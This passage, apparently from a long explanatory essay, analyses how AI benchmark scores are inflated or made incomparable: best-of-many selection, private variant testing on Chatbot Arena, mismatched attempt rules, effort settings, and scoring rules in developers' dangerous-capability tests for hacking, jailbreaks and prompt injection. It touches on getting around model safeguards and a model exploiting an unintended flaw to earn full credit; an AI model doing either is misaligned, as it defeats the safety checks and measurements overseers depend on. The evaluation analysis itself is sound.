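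Even an exclusion rule fixed in advance can favour a model that causes the excluded failures. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and runs out of memory on 10. Counting the crashes as failures gives 60%, and dropping them gives 67%. If the agent wrote programs that wasted memory, its users would suffer the same crashes, so 60% is the right score. If another program on the server used up the memory, the tester should repeat the ten attempts. Singh and Vempati could easily tell these kinds of failure apart because their models only returned text. For agents that run programs for hours, the tester has to examine what caused each crash, in high-scoring runs as well as low-scoring ones.

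## Reporting only the strongest configuration

When a tester reruns one setup and publishes the best score, the whole gain is luck. Trying different setups can also find real improvements, such as a prompt that suits the model, a harness that recovers from errors, or a better amount of reasoning. The highest-scoring of ten configurations is therefore usually better than the average one, but by less than the gap in their scores, because luck also helped it score highest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

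### How much of the winner's lead is real

The formula for a lucky training seed's lead also applies to configurations. With *A* as the variance of their true scores and *E* as the variance of the noise in each measured score,

expected true lead = observed lead × *A* / (*A* + *E*)

where a lead is the distance from the average of all the candidates. The ratio is the slope of the line that best predicts true scores from measured ones, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the measured scores. A measured score is the true score plus independent noise, so the covariance is *A* and the variance is *A* + *E*. Pulling a score back towards the average in this way is called shrinkage.

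If ten configurations have true scores that average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(9 + 4), or 3.6 points. The best of the ten is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or 65.5%. Nine thirteenths of that lead is real, so the configuration's expected true score is about 63.8%. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the best would still be expected to measure 63.4%, but its expected true score would be 60.7%, because four fifths of its lead would come from noise.

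A tester can estimate *E* by repeating some of the runs, then subtract it from the variance of all the measured scores to get *A*. This estimate is rough when there are few configurations. The formula also treats every configuration as a draw from one bell curve, so it shrinks the score too much if one configuration really is far better than the rest.

Repeated runs on the same tasks don't remove all of the luck, because a prompt may happen to suit those tasks. A fresh test set removes that luck too, so the winner's expected score there is its true score, 63.8% in the first example. A tester with no spare tasks can choose on one half of the benchmark and report the score on the other half. Halving the tasks doubles the noise variance to 8, which makes the choice less reliable and lowers the winner's expected true score by 0.4 points, to 63.4%. The reported score is also noisier, but it has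 no selection effect.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

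Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let companies test several versions of a model under code names, then publish one and withdraw the others without revealing their scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image questions brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because the team identified the makers by asking the models who had built them. The abstract of the paper's conference version describes an unnamed provider testing 27 variants before its public model took second place.

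Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. But their main finding does not depend on trusting a competitor, because the leaderboard's operators agree that companies may test many variants.

Meta's entry also differed from the model it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made clearer that its "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised to please human voters. The operators then added the public version to the site.

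How much a company gains from private testing is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest rating found. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for twenty in their main text. The first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points between the measured ratings by the expected-maximum formula, and the second only 27. The simulated gain therefore depends mainly on the assumed spread between variants. In another simulation, a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if its maker picks the best of several variants while the rival submits only one.

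In one of two small experiments on the real site, the team also entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Their margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models should differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With noise of that size, choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 adds about 22. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it is enough to pass several models where ratings are close together.

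In the second experiment, the team entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the versions probably differed in quality, although luck may have widened the gap.

Private testing also gives a company data. Cohere increased its share of the site's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three variants instead of one. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures. Raising Arena data from none to 70% of the mixture increased the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Fresh votes would not remove this kind of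 gain, because new voters ask similar questions, but the gain may be of little use to people who use the model for something else.

### The operators' reply and the later rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the 100-point figure, saying that the simulation had drawn scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. LMArena ran its own simulation, based on real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the training experiment did not measure human votes.

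The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the original simulation confused real differences between variants (*A*) with luck (*E*). A benchmark is meant to identify the best variant, and the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. The operators are right that only luck makes a released model's rating wrong.

But their estimate of that luck depends on the number of votes, because noise shrinks with the square root of that number. The 11 points would be about 19 with 1,000 votes, the minimum in the site's later policies. New votes remove the luck only gradually if the rating still includes the old ones. After 3,000 votes in testing and 2,000 after release, three fifths of the original excess would remain. The site can avoid this by discarding the older votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes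 cast since the start of that month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which gives no reason for the change.

The operators had also replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. This disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, because a company could still enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. The withdrawn models' scores would have shown how well the company's models usually do.

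Fairness was also disputed. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even if every provider has the same permission, a laboratory that can afford to train only one model is at a disadvantage because it has no other variants to choose from.

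Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal. They first planned that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's rating would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The policy LMArena (2025) issued in September applies to more models but is less exact. Any model the site tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until it has "enough" fresh votes.

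By April 2026, the site had also added rules for models listed shortly before their release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the company to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and the site removes the entry if the two differ. This addresses the problem with Llama 4. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

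The newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules but still lets companies test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. A reader can now see that a rating is partly based on pre-release votes, but not how many other variants the company tried.

### A field's best score is also a maximum

Even if every company submitted only one model, the top score on a leaderboard would still be the highest of many noisy scores. Møllersen and Holsbø argue that the state of the art, as researchers usually report it, is therefore a biased estimate. In their example from the first section, 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% produce a best score of 91.7% on average, even though no team did anything wrong.

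The chance that at least one of many classifiers reaches a given score follows the pass@k formula, with classifiers in place of attempts. In the example, a single classifier has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of scoring 92.13% or more on the 3,000 items. With 1,000 classifiers, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 1 in 40.

An inflated winning score may not matter much within a competition, since equally good teams have the same chance of winning, but it matters to anyone who treats the score as a measure of the technology. Møllersen and Holsbø imagine a health care provider that will invest in automatic tumour detection once accuracy passes 80%. An inflated score could lead the provider to invest too early. It also raises the score a new method needs to look interesting, which gives the method's inventors a reason to try more configurations themselves.

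Real classifiers often fail on the same items and differ in quality, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example. Møllersen and Holsbø cite an earlier study that built new test sets for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, but the best methods stayed in the same order, so rankings can hold even when the scores are too high.

### Comparing 64 attempts with one

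A developer can also gain an advantage by scoring the two models in a comparison under different rules. In February 2025, xAI published a chart of scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest that showed two versions of its new model, Grok 3, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. xAI's highest scores used consensus@64, a vote among 64 attempts. OpenAI employees pointed out that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same method (*Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks*, 2025).

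The difference was large enough to reverse the result. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives these figures:

| Model | Single attempt | Consensus@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | Not in xAI's chart |

Both xAI models beat o3-mini-high's 86.6 with voting, but neither does with a single attempt. The larger Grok model scores higher than the smaller one with voting and lower without it. Voting added 16 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller, so subtracting the same amount from both scores would not have corrected the chart. The single-attempt results do not show a secure lead for OpenAI, because the contest has only 30 questions and the 4.6-point gap between o3-mini-high and Grok 3 mini is less than one and a half questions.

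xAI had published its single-attempt scores, so it did not hide the weaker numbers. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin insisted that the company had done nothing wrong and pointed to OpenAI's own past conduct, according to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025). Even if OpenAI had made similar charts, that would not have made this comparison equal.

Unequal comparisons still appear, though a recent one is milder and clearly labelled. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic normally averages five attempts per task, so voting across attempts does not inflate its main results. But its chart for ArXivMath, a test drawn from recent research papers, includes extra bars for Claude models with tools and shows rival models only without them. Mythos 5.1 scored 93.9% with tools and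 91.3% without, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7% without. Mythos 5.1 therefore leads by 4.6 points when neither model uses tools, but by 7.2 if a reader compares its score with tools to GPT-5.6 Sol's score without them.

### Effort levels on FrontierCode

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and during a task. The same Anthropic card reports most of its results at maximum effort. But for FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks from real open-source projects, it compares Fable 5.1 at medium effort with the older Fable 5 at extra-high effort, the second-highest of five levels. On the extended version, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% and Fable 5 scored 64.9%. On the main version, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% and Fable 5 scored 53.5%.

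Each model's score is reported at its best effort level. Fable 5's score kept rising with effort, while Fable 5.1's peaked at medium. Anthropic attributes the decline above medium to the grading rules. FrontierCode tests whether a maintainer could accept a change without editing it, so altering any file outside the task counts as a failure, even if the change is helpful. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 solved more of the tasks correctly but also made more small unrequested additions, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. An instruction to be brief reduced these additions, but Anthropic reported the scores from the official version of the test, which doesn't include that instruction.

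Picking the best of five effort levels could inflate the score through luck. If all five were equally good and their noise was independent, the inflation would average 1.16 standard deviations. But the separate grades help explain the fall here, because correctness rose while scope violations became more common. Anthropic also applied the same rule to both models. The rule made the new model look better than using maximum effort throughout would have, but Anthropic states both levels in the card and reports that the new model lost.

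Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at low and medium effort but lower from high effort upwards, so a single pair of scores cannot show which model is better at this work. Fable 5.1 was cheaper at every level, by about half at the three lower ones and about 30% at the two highest. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* had announced that Fable 5 led other frontier models on this benchmark even at medium effort. That claim and the later comparison use different settings for the same model, and a reader who overlooked the labels could easily confuse them.

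More effort does not always help on other tests either. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high.

### When nobody names the version

A model's name can cover several checkpoints, the versions saved during training. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Some outsiders concluded that its hacking abilities were no better than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that part of the disagreement came from two versions sharing a name. Some testers had used an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

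Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. In one simulated network attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, the April version succeeded completely in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The checkpoints caused some of the confusion, but several early comparisons also relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which left little room to show a difference.

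An unnamed version made Mythos Preview look weaker than it was, but the same error can also make a model look stronger. ARC Prize, which maintains a set of reasoning puzzles, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release. According to *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks*, ARC Prize later said that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The earlier score may have been accurate, but customers could not buy the system that achieved it.

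### When the best configuration is the relevant one

Users tune their systems too, which is a good reason for publishing a model's best configuration. A software company that adopts a model will rewrite prompts, adjust the effort setting and choose a harness, so a score from a careless first setup would understate what the model can achieve.

This argument works only if customers can get the same configuration at a price they accept. The tested version of o3 failed that condition. Grok 4 Heavy, a later xAI product that uses several agents together, meets it. According to Scientific American, xAI sold access for $300 a month, compared with $30 for the regular Grok 4. A score for the expensive product is useful to its buyers, as long as nobody presents it as the score of the cheaper one.

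Users must also be able to find a good configuration without the benchmark's answers. A programming team can try five effort levels on its own past tasks and check the results with its tests. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a medical question can't check the results this way and will probably keep the default settings, so the default score is more informative for that person.

Even a team that tunes carefully may prefer a configuration other than the one that scored highest on the benchmark. Medium effort was best for Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode because the grader rejected every change outside the task. A team that welcomes extra changes, such as an updated help page, might do better with high effort, where the model solved more tasks correctly.

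Finally, a fair comparison requires similar tuning for competing models. Suppose two models are equally good, but a developer tries ten configurations of its own model and only one of the competitor's. With the spread and noise of the earlier example, the developer's model would score 63.8% on fresh tasks and the competitor's 60%. Because testing on fresh tasks removes the luck, this lead is real for the two setups as tested, but it would disappear once customers tuned the competitor's model with equal care.

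Developers rarely know how to get the most from a rival's model, so running each model in its maker's harness is a reasonable compromise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its models in its own Claude Code and took GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 37.3% from the public leaderboard, where the model had run in OpenAI's Codex at maximum effort. Readers can also check Anthropic's own testing against the leaderboard, which lists Claude Opus 5 at 51.8%, close to the 52.3% that Anthropic measured.

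Publishing results for the whole range of settings makes the developer's choice of configuration matter less. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tested several models at different effort levels on its own benchmark and recorded the cost of each. Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium effort, where it cost $3.53 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort and cost $5.69 per task. A buyer who sees all the scores and costs can choose a configuration that fits their budget, including one the developer would not have advertised.

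## How attempt rules differ between developers' safety reports

Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. They publish the results in system cards, where each test has its own rule for turning several attempts into one score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, tabulated the rules used in 2025: pass@12 for hacking challenges, consensus@32 for biology questions, and often pass@1 for tests of whether a model could improve AI systems.

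These rules can give very different scores for the same ability. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@12 is 72%. The task would usually count as failed under consensus@32, because some wrong answer would probably be more common than the right one. A reader who compared the three percentages could conclude that the model was much better at hacking than at biology, even if it was equally good at both.

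By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal hacking challenges because they had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Two of the newer tests are ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known security flaws, and SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Developers still differ in how many attempts they make (*n*), how many attempts count toward each score (*k*), and how they combine the results.

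| Developer and test | *n* per task | *k* | How attempts become a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 5 | 5 | Pool everything achieved in any attempt |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 5 in each of two setups | 1 and 3 | Average the attempts, and separately pool three chosen at random |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 4 | 1 and 4 | Average the attempts, and separately count tasks solved at least once |
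| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Varies | *n* | Count a success only if the model withstands every attack |
| OpenAI, SHP2 protein test | Not stated | Not stated | Publish the higher score of two model versions |
| Anthropic, smart contracts | 8 | 8 | Keep the best attempt |

The smart-contract test dates from May 2026 and the others from September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a newer model with its own system card.

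### How ExploitBench awards points

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It divides an attack into 16 capabilities, or flags. The lowest is reaching the flawed code, and the highest is code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choice.

During an attempt, a model can submit its work for grading as often as it likes, and it keeps every flag it earns. The grader runs each submission three times under randomised conditions and awards a flag only if all three runs succeed. The headline result pools three attempts, so a flag counts if the model earned it in any of them. The benchmark therefore requires exploits to work reliably but doesn't require the model to produce them reliably.

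Lee and Brumley pool attempts to find the most a model can do, and they report its consistency separately. They say that among similar benchmarks, CyberGym pools 30 attempts and ExploitGym uses only one. Cost limits the number of attempts. One attempt by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so 30 attempts at each of the 41 flaws would have cost about $250,000.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt reached code execution, the model got all 16 flags for that flaw. Otherwise, its score was the number of different flags earned across the five attempts, divided by 16. The benchmark ends an attempt as soon as it reaches code execution, so without the full-credit rule, a quick success could earn fewer flags than a slow one. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

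Anthropic also made five attempts at each flaw with Claude Mythos 5.1, but in two setups. The model worked undisturbed in the plain arm, while in the nudged arm the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early without reaching code execution. The model averaged 11.80 flags per attempt in the plain arm and 12.61 in the nudged arm. Anthropic also charted a score that pools three randomly chosen attempts, and counted 222 full successes in 410 attempts across both arms.

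### Which ExploitBench scores are comparable

Anthropic's average of 11.80 flags out of 16, or 74%, reflects a typical attempt. It can't be compared directly with Astra's 100%, because OpenAI's figure combines everything achieved across five attempts.

The counts of full successes don't show which model is better either. To score 100%, Astra had to reach code execution at least once on every flaw, which requires only 41 successes in 205 attempts, or 20%. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 54% of its attempts, but it had ten attempts per flaw across the two arms, so its 222 successes could cover anywhere from 23 flaws to all 41.

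Probability gives a more realistic estimate for Astra. Suppose it had the same chance *p* of success on each flaw. Its chance of a perfect score would be

[1 − (1 − *p*)⁵]⁴¹

which reaches one half when *p* is about 56%. If some flaws were harder than others, the average chance would have to be higher still. Since Astra also got a perfect score at its lowest effort setting, it probably succeeds more often per attempt than Mythos 5.1. How much more often is impossible to tell from a score of 100%.

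Anthropic's score from three random attempts is closest to the benchmark's own rule. Choosing the three at random avoids the selection effect of keeping the best three. Lee and Brumley similarly used only the first three seeds in their headline results, because they had five attempts for each Anthropic model but three for the others. Averaging over all ten possible groups of three from the five attempts would be less noisy, for the same reason that the unbiased pass@k formula uses every attempt.

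Pooling five attempts instead of three can raise a score considerably. A flag that a model earns in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of appearing at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in five. Extra attempts make a per-attempt average more precise without raising it. Anthropic's 11.80 is therefore comparable with another model's average from the plain arm, even if that model had only three attempts. But Anthropic warns that it ran Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, while some public results may come from models with safeguards on.

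Anthropic's earlier *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%. This looks close to the 54% for Mythos 5.1, but comparing them can mislead because the 51% counts every flaw on which Mythos Preview succeeded at least once in six attempts, three in each arm.

Mythos Preview succeeded in a much smaller share of attempts than Anthropic's newer model, although the newer model's 54% includes nudged attempts. In the plain arm, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 flaws, and Lee and Brumley found that the median on these flaws was two successes in three attempts. That implies between 28 and 44 successes in 123 attempts, or 23% to 36%.

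Combining the arms causes a further problem, because nudging affects models differently. Lee and Brumley found that with nudging, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier of capabilities on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8, down from 16. They kept the arms separate so that a model's willingness to follow instructions would not distort the measure of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws in the plain arm and 16 with nudging. Three of those 16 were flaws on which it had failed in the plain arm, so the combined total was 21.

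OpenAI's own models are easier to compare. Its launch announcement gives 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had slightly changed its scoring rule and test infrastructure since Sol's system card, which raised scores a little, so Astra's result is not directly comparable with the figure in that card. The announcement also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 70%, but it doesn't give the number of attempts behind any of the scores. If the 70% came from three pooled attempts, Opus 5 had two fewer chances at each flaw.

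### What counts as a success

OpenAI thinks its ExploitBench scores may be too high because models learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to reach code execution, which earns all 16 flags under the full-credit rule.

ExploitGym counts a success only if an AI judge finds that the model exploited the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks by this standard, and on 226 if any route counted.

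To avoid remembered flaws, OpenAI built another version of ExploitBench from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and warns that some of the flaws may not allow code execution. The scoring rule also seems to have changed, so the whole drop from 100% can't be attributed to memory or difficulty. OpenAI describes the new score as a rate of code execution. If the score counted how many of the 20 flaws Astra beat at least once, it would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% must average several attempts per flaw.

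Sol scored 5.5% on the new version, which OpenAI attributes partly to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns per attempt. In a similar setup where Sol reached fewer limits, it scored 11.5%. Astra's score is seven times the first figure and about three times the second.

The same kind of arithmetic is less informative for OpenAI's test of self-improvement, in which a model looks for the causes of 41 bugs from real research experiments. Astra's score of 78.05% is 32 out of 41, so each bug received a single verdict. The score fits either one attempt per bug or several attempts with a success counted if any of them worked, and OpenAI does not state which rule it used. OpenAI reports that Astra was below the level that would indicate a high capability for self-improvement, and the score would be stronger evidence of that if it pooled several attempts per bug than if it allowed only one.

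### SRE-Bench and the meaning of pass@4

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench. The team, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote 19 programs from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. They built the programs with different settings and protections to produce 262 tasks. A model solves a task only by completing all six of its parts.

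OpenAI reports that Astra scored 88.0% at pass@1 and 99.2% at pass@4, but describes the second figure as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials". Taken literally, that would mean running the whole benchmark four times and reporting the best run, which would give a much lower score than pass@4.

A run of 262 independent tasks with an average success rate of 88.0% has a standard deviation of at most

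√(0.88 × 0.12 / 262) = 2.0 points

The highest of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of four runs should score about 88.0 + 1.03 × 2.0, or 90.1%. A run that scored 99.2% would be more than five standard deviations above the average, so OpenAI must have taken the best of four attempts separately for each task. Spence and colleagues, who created the benchmark, confirm this by defining pass@4 as the share of tasks that at least one of four attempts solved.

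Their data also imply that Astra solved 73% of the tasks in all four attempts, a figure that neither they nor OpenAI highlight. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at least once, or 260 of the 262. It had mixed results on 69 of those, which leaves 191 that it solved every time. Since it failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts overall, its results on this benchmark are 99% for at least one success, 88% for a typical attempt and 73% for four successes in a row.

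Spence and colleagues did not test any method for picking the right attempt without the benchmark's grader, so users who lack the grader cannot expect the 99% success rate.

For Sol, pass@1 was 55.9% and pass@4 was 68.7%. The best of four whole runs would again be lower than pass@4, at about 59%. If all tasks had been equally hard for Sol, pass@4 would have been 96%, so most of its failures came from tasks it repeatedly fails.

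Pass@4 also narrows the gap between strong models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% at pass@1 and 98.1% at pass@4 in a similar test without safeguards. Astra led it by 5.9 points at pass@1 but by 1.1 points, or three tasks, at pass@4.

Changing the reasoning effort made a larger difference than allowing more attempts. Sol's pass@1 rose from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum effort, whereas three extra attempts at maximum effort added about 13 points. Spence and colleagues put the cost of all 16,768 attempts in the tests without safeguards at about $566,000, or $34 per attempt.

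### Different conditions in one row

OpenAI lists Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench next to 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. Both figures match results from Spence and colleagues, who obtained them under very different conditions. They tested Astra and Sol in OpenAI's own harness, without safeguards or budget limits. Opus 5's score comes from a separate test with safeguards on, a common harness, and limits of 500 steps and six hours. Astra and Sol also took that restricted test, so a fairer comparison is possible.

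| Model | Unrestricted, pass@1 | Restricted, share of gradable tasks | Restricted, share of all 262 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 82.3% (149 of 181) | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 31.5% (80 of 254) | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 12.5% (32 of 256) | 12.2% |

Sol leads Opus 5 by 43 points in OpenAI's comparison, but by 19 points under equal conditions. Astra is far ahead of both in every column.

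The last two columns differ because some attempts produced nothing to grade, usually after the model refused on safety grounds or ran out of room for text. Spence and colleagues leave these tasks out. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard for the same benchmark, counts them as failures. Astra refused often enough that this choice changes its score by 25 points. Counting refusals as failures measures how useful the released model is for this work but understates what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

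OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.4% on a biology test about correcting laboratory mistakes when refusals were counted as wrong, and 63.5% after adjusting for refusals. Both scores exceed 36.4%, the level OpenAI uses to indicate expert performance, so the treatment of refusals did not affect the conclusion here.

Outside testers can also report more than one measure. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. Sol solved six at least once, with an average of 27%. Astra looks 1.5 times as capable as Sol on the first measure and more than twice as capable on the second.

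Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also shows that success in a test may not amount to success in the real world. In one browser test, Irregular switched off a protective layer that ordinary browsers use, so an attacker would need a further flaw to take over an ordinary browser completely.

### Keeping the most profitable attempt

The smart-contract test measures how much money each model can steal in a simulation, instead of a success rate. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues gave models eight attempts at each of 12 contracts with real flaws, kept the best result for each contract, and added up the amounts.

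Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. The $35 million is an estimate of what a thief could gain by trying each contract repeatedly and keeping the most profitable result. A single attempt at each contract would usually bring in less.

Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit every contract. Such a result can depend partly on luck. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and failing on a valuable contract can lower its total by millions of dollars.

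### When every attempt must succeed

In some jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attacks in the budget. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that it should refuse. In these tests, an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and changes its approach based on the answers.

Requiring a model to withstand every attack is all-k success applied to defence. A model that withstands each attack with a probability of 99% has a 90% chance of withstanding ten independent attacks, but only a 37% chance of withstanding a hundred. For the attacker, the same test is pass@*n*, because one success is enough. More attempts therefore make a model look more dangerous on a hacking test and less secure on a jailbreak test.

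OpenAI doesn't use this rule for every attack. In its tests of prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to redirect an agent, it reports the defence's average success rate per attack, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This gain of less than four points has a much larger effect over many attacks. If attacks were independent and equally strong, a model with the higher rate would withstand all of 100 attacks 81% of the time, compared with 2% for a model with the lower rate.

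Real attacks are neither independent nor equally strong. If a few attacks nearly always work and the rest nearly always fail, an attacker gains little from repeating a failed attack and much more from finding one that works. The average success rate does not distinguish this case from one where every attack has a small chance of working. Results for several values of *n*, which OpenAI publishes for the multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguish them better.

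### The higher of two model versions

In the SHP2 test, a model predicts how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. OpenAI uses the test as an indirect sign of whether a model could help design dangerous biological agents, and provisionally set the warning level at 0.60.

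OpenAI tested two versions of Astra. The standard version scored 0.40, and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI uses for subjects it trains its released models to refuse, scored 0.35. OpenAI put the higher score in its table. Reporting the higher of two scores adds a selection effect, but even the higher score was well below the warning level.

Testing only the helpful-only version doesn't always give the higher score, even though that version should refuse less. It scored lower than the standard version on SHP2. On another biology test, which has a warning level of 0.75, it scored 0.45 and the standard version scored 0.42. OpenAI gives both scores in the text for each of these tests, so readers can see how much the choice of version matters.

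## How many attempts a dangerous-capability test should allow

One verified success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows much less, because the next attempt might succeed. This matters most in rule-out tests, where a developer uses a low score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and so needs no stronger safeguards. The strength of that argument depends on how many attempts the developer made, and the developer should set that number according to what an attacker could do with the same model.

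The asymmetry applies to whether an ability exists, not to how often a model causes harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%, in a test of 520 prompts. Finding no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Finding one also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and finding one favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. Rule-out tests usually look for rare successes, so they resemble the case with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

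### What a series of failures rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the true success rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes *B* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(*B*/*n*).

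| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance with 10 attempts, at most | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
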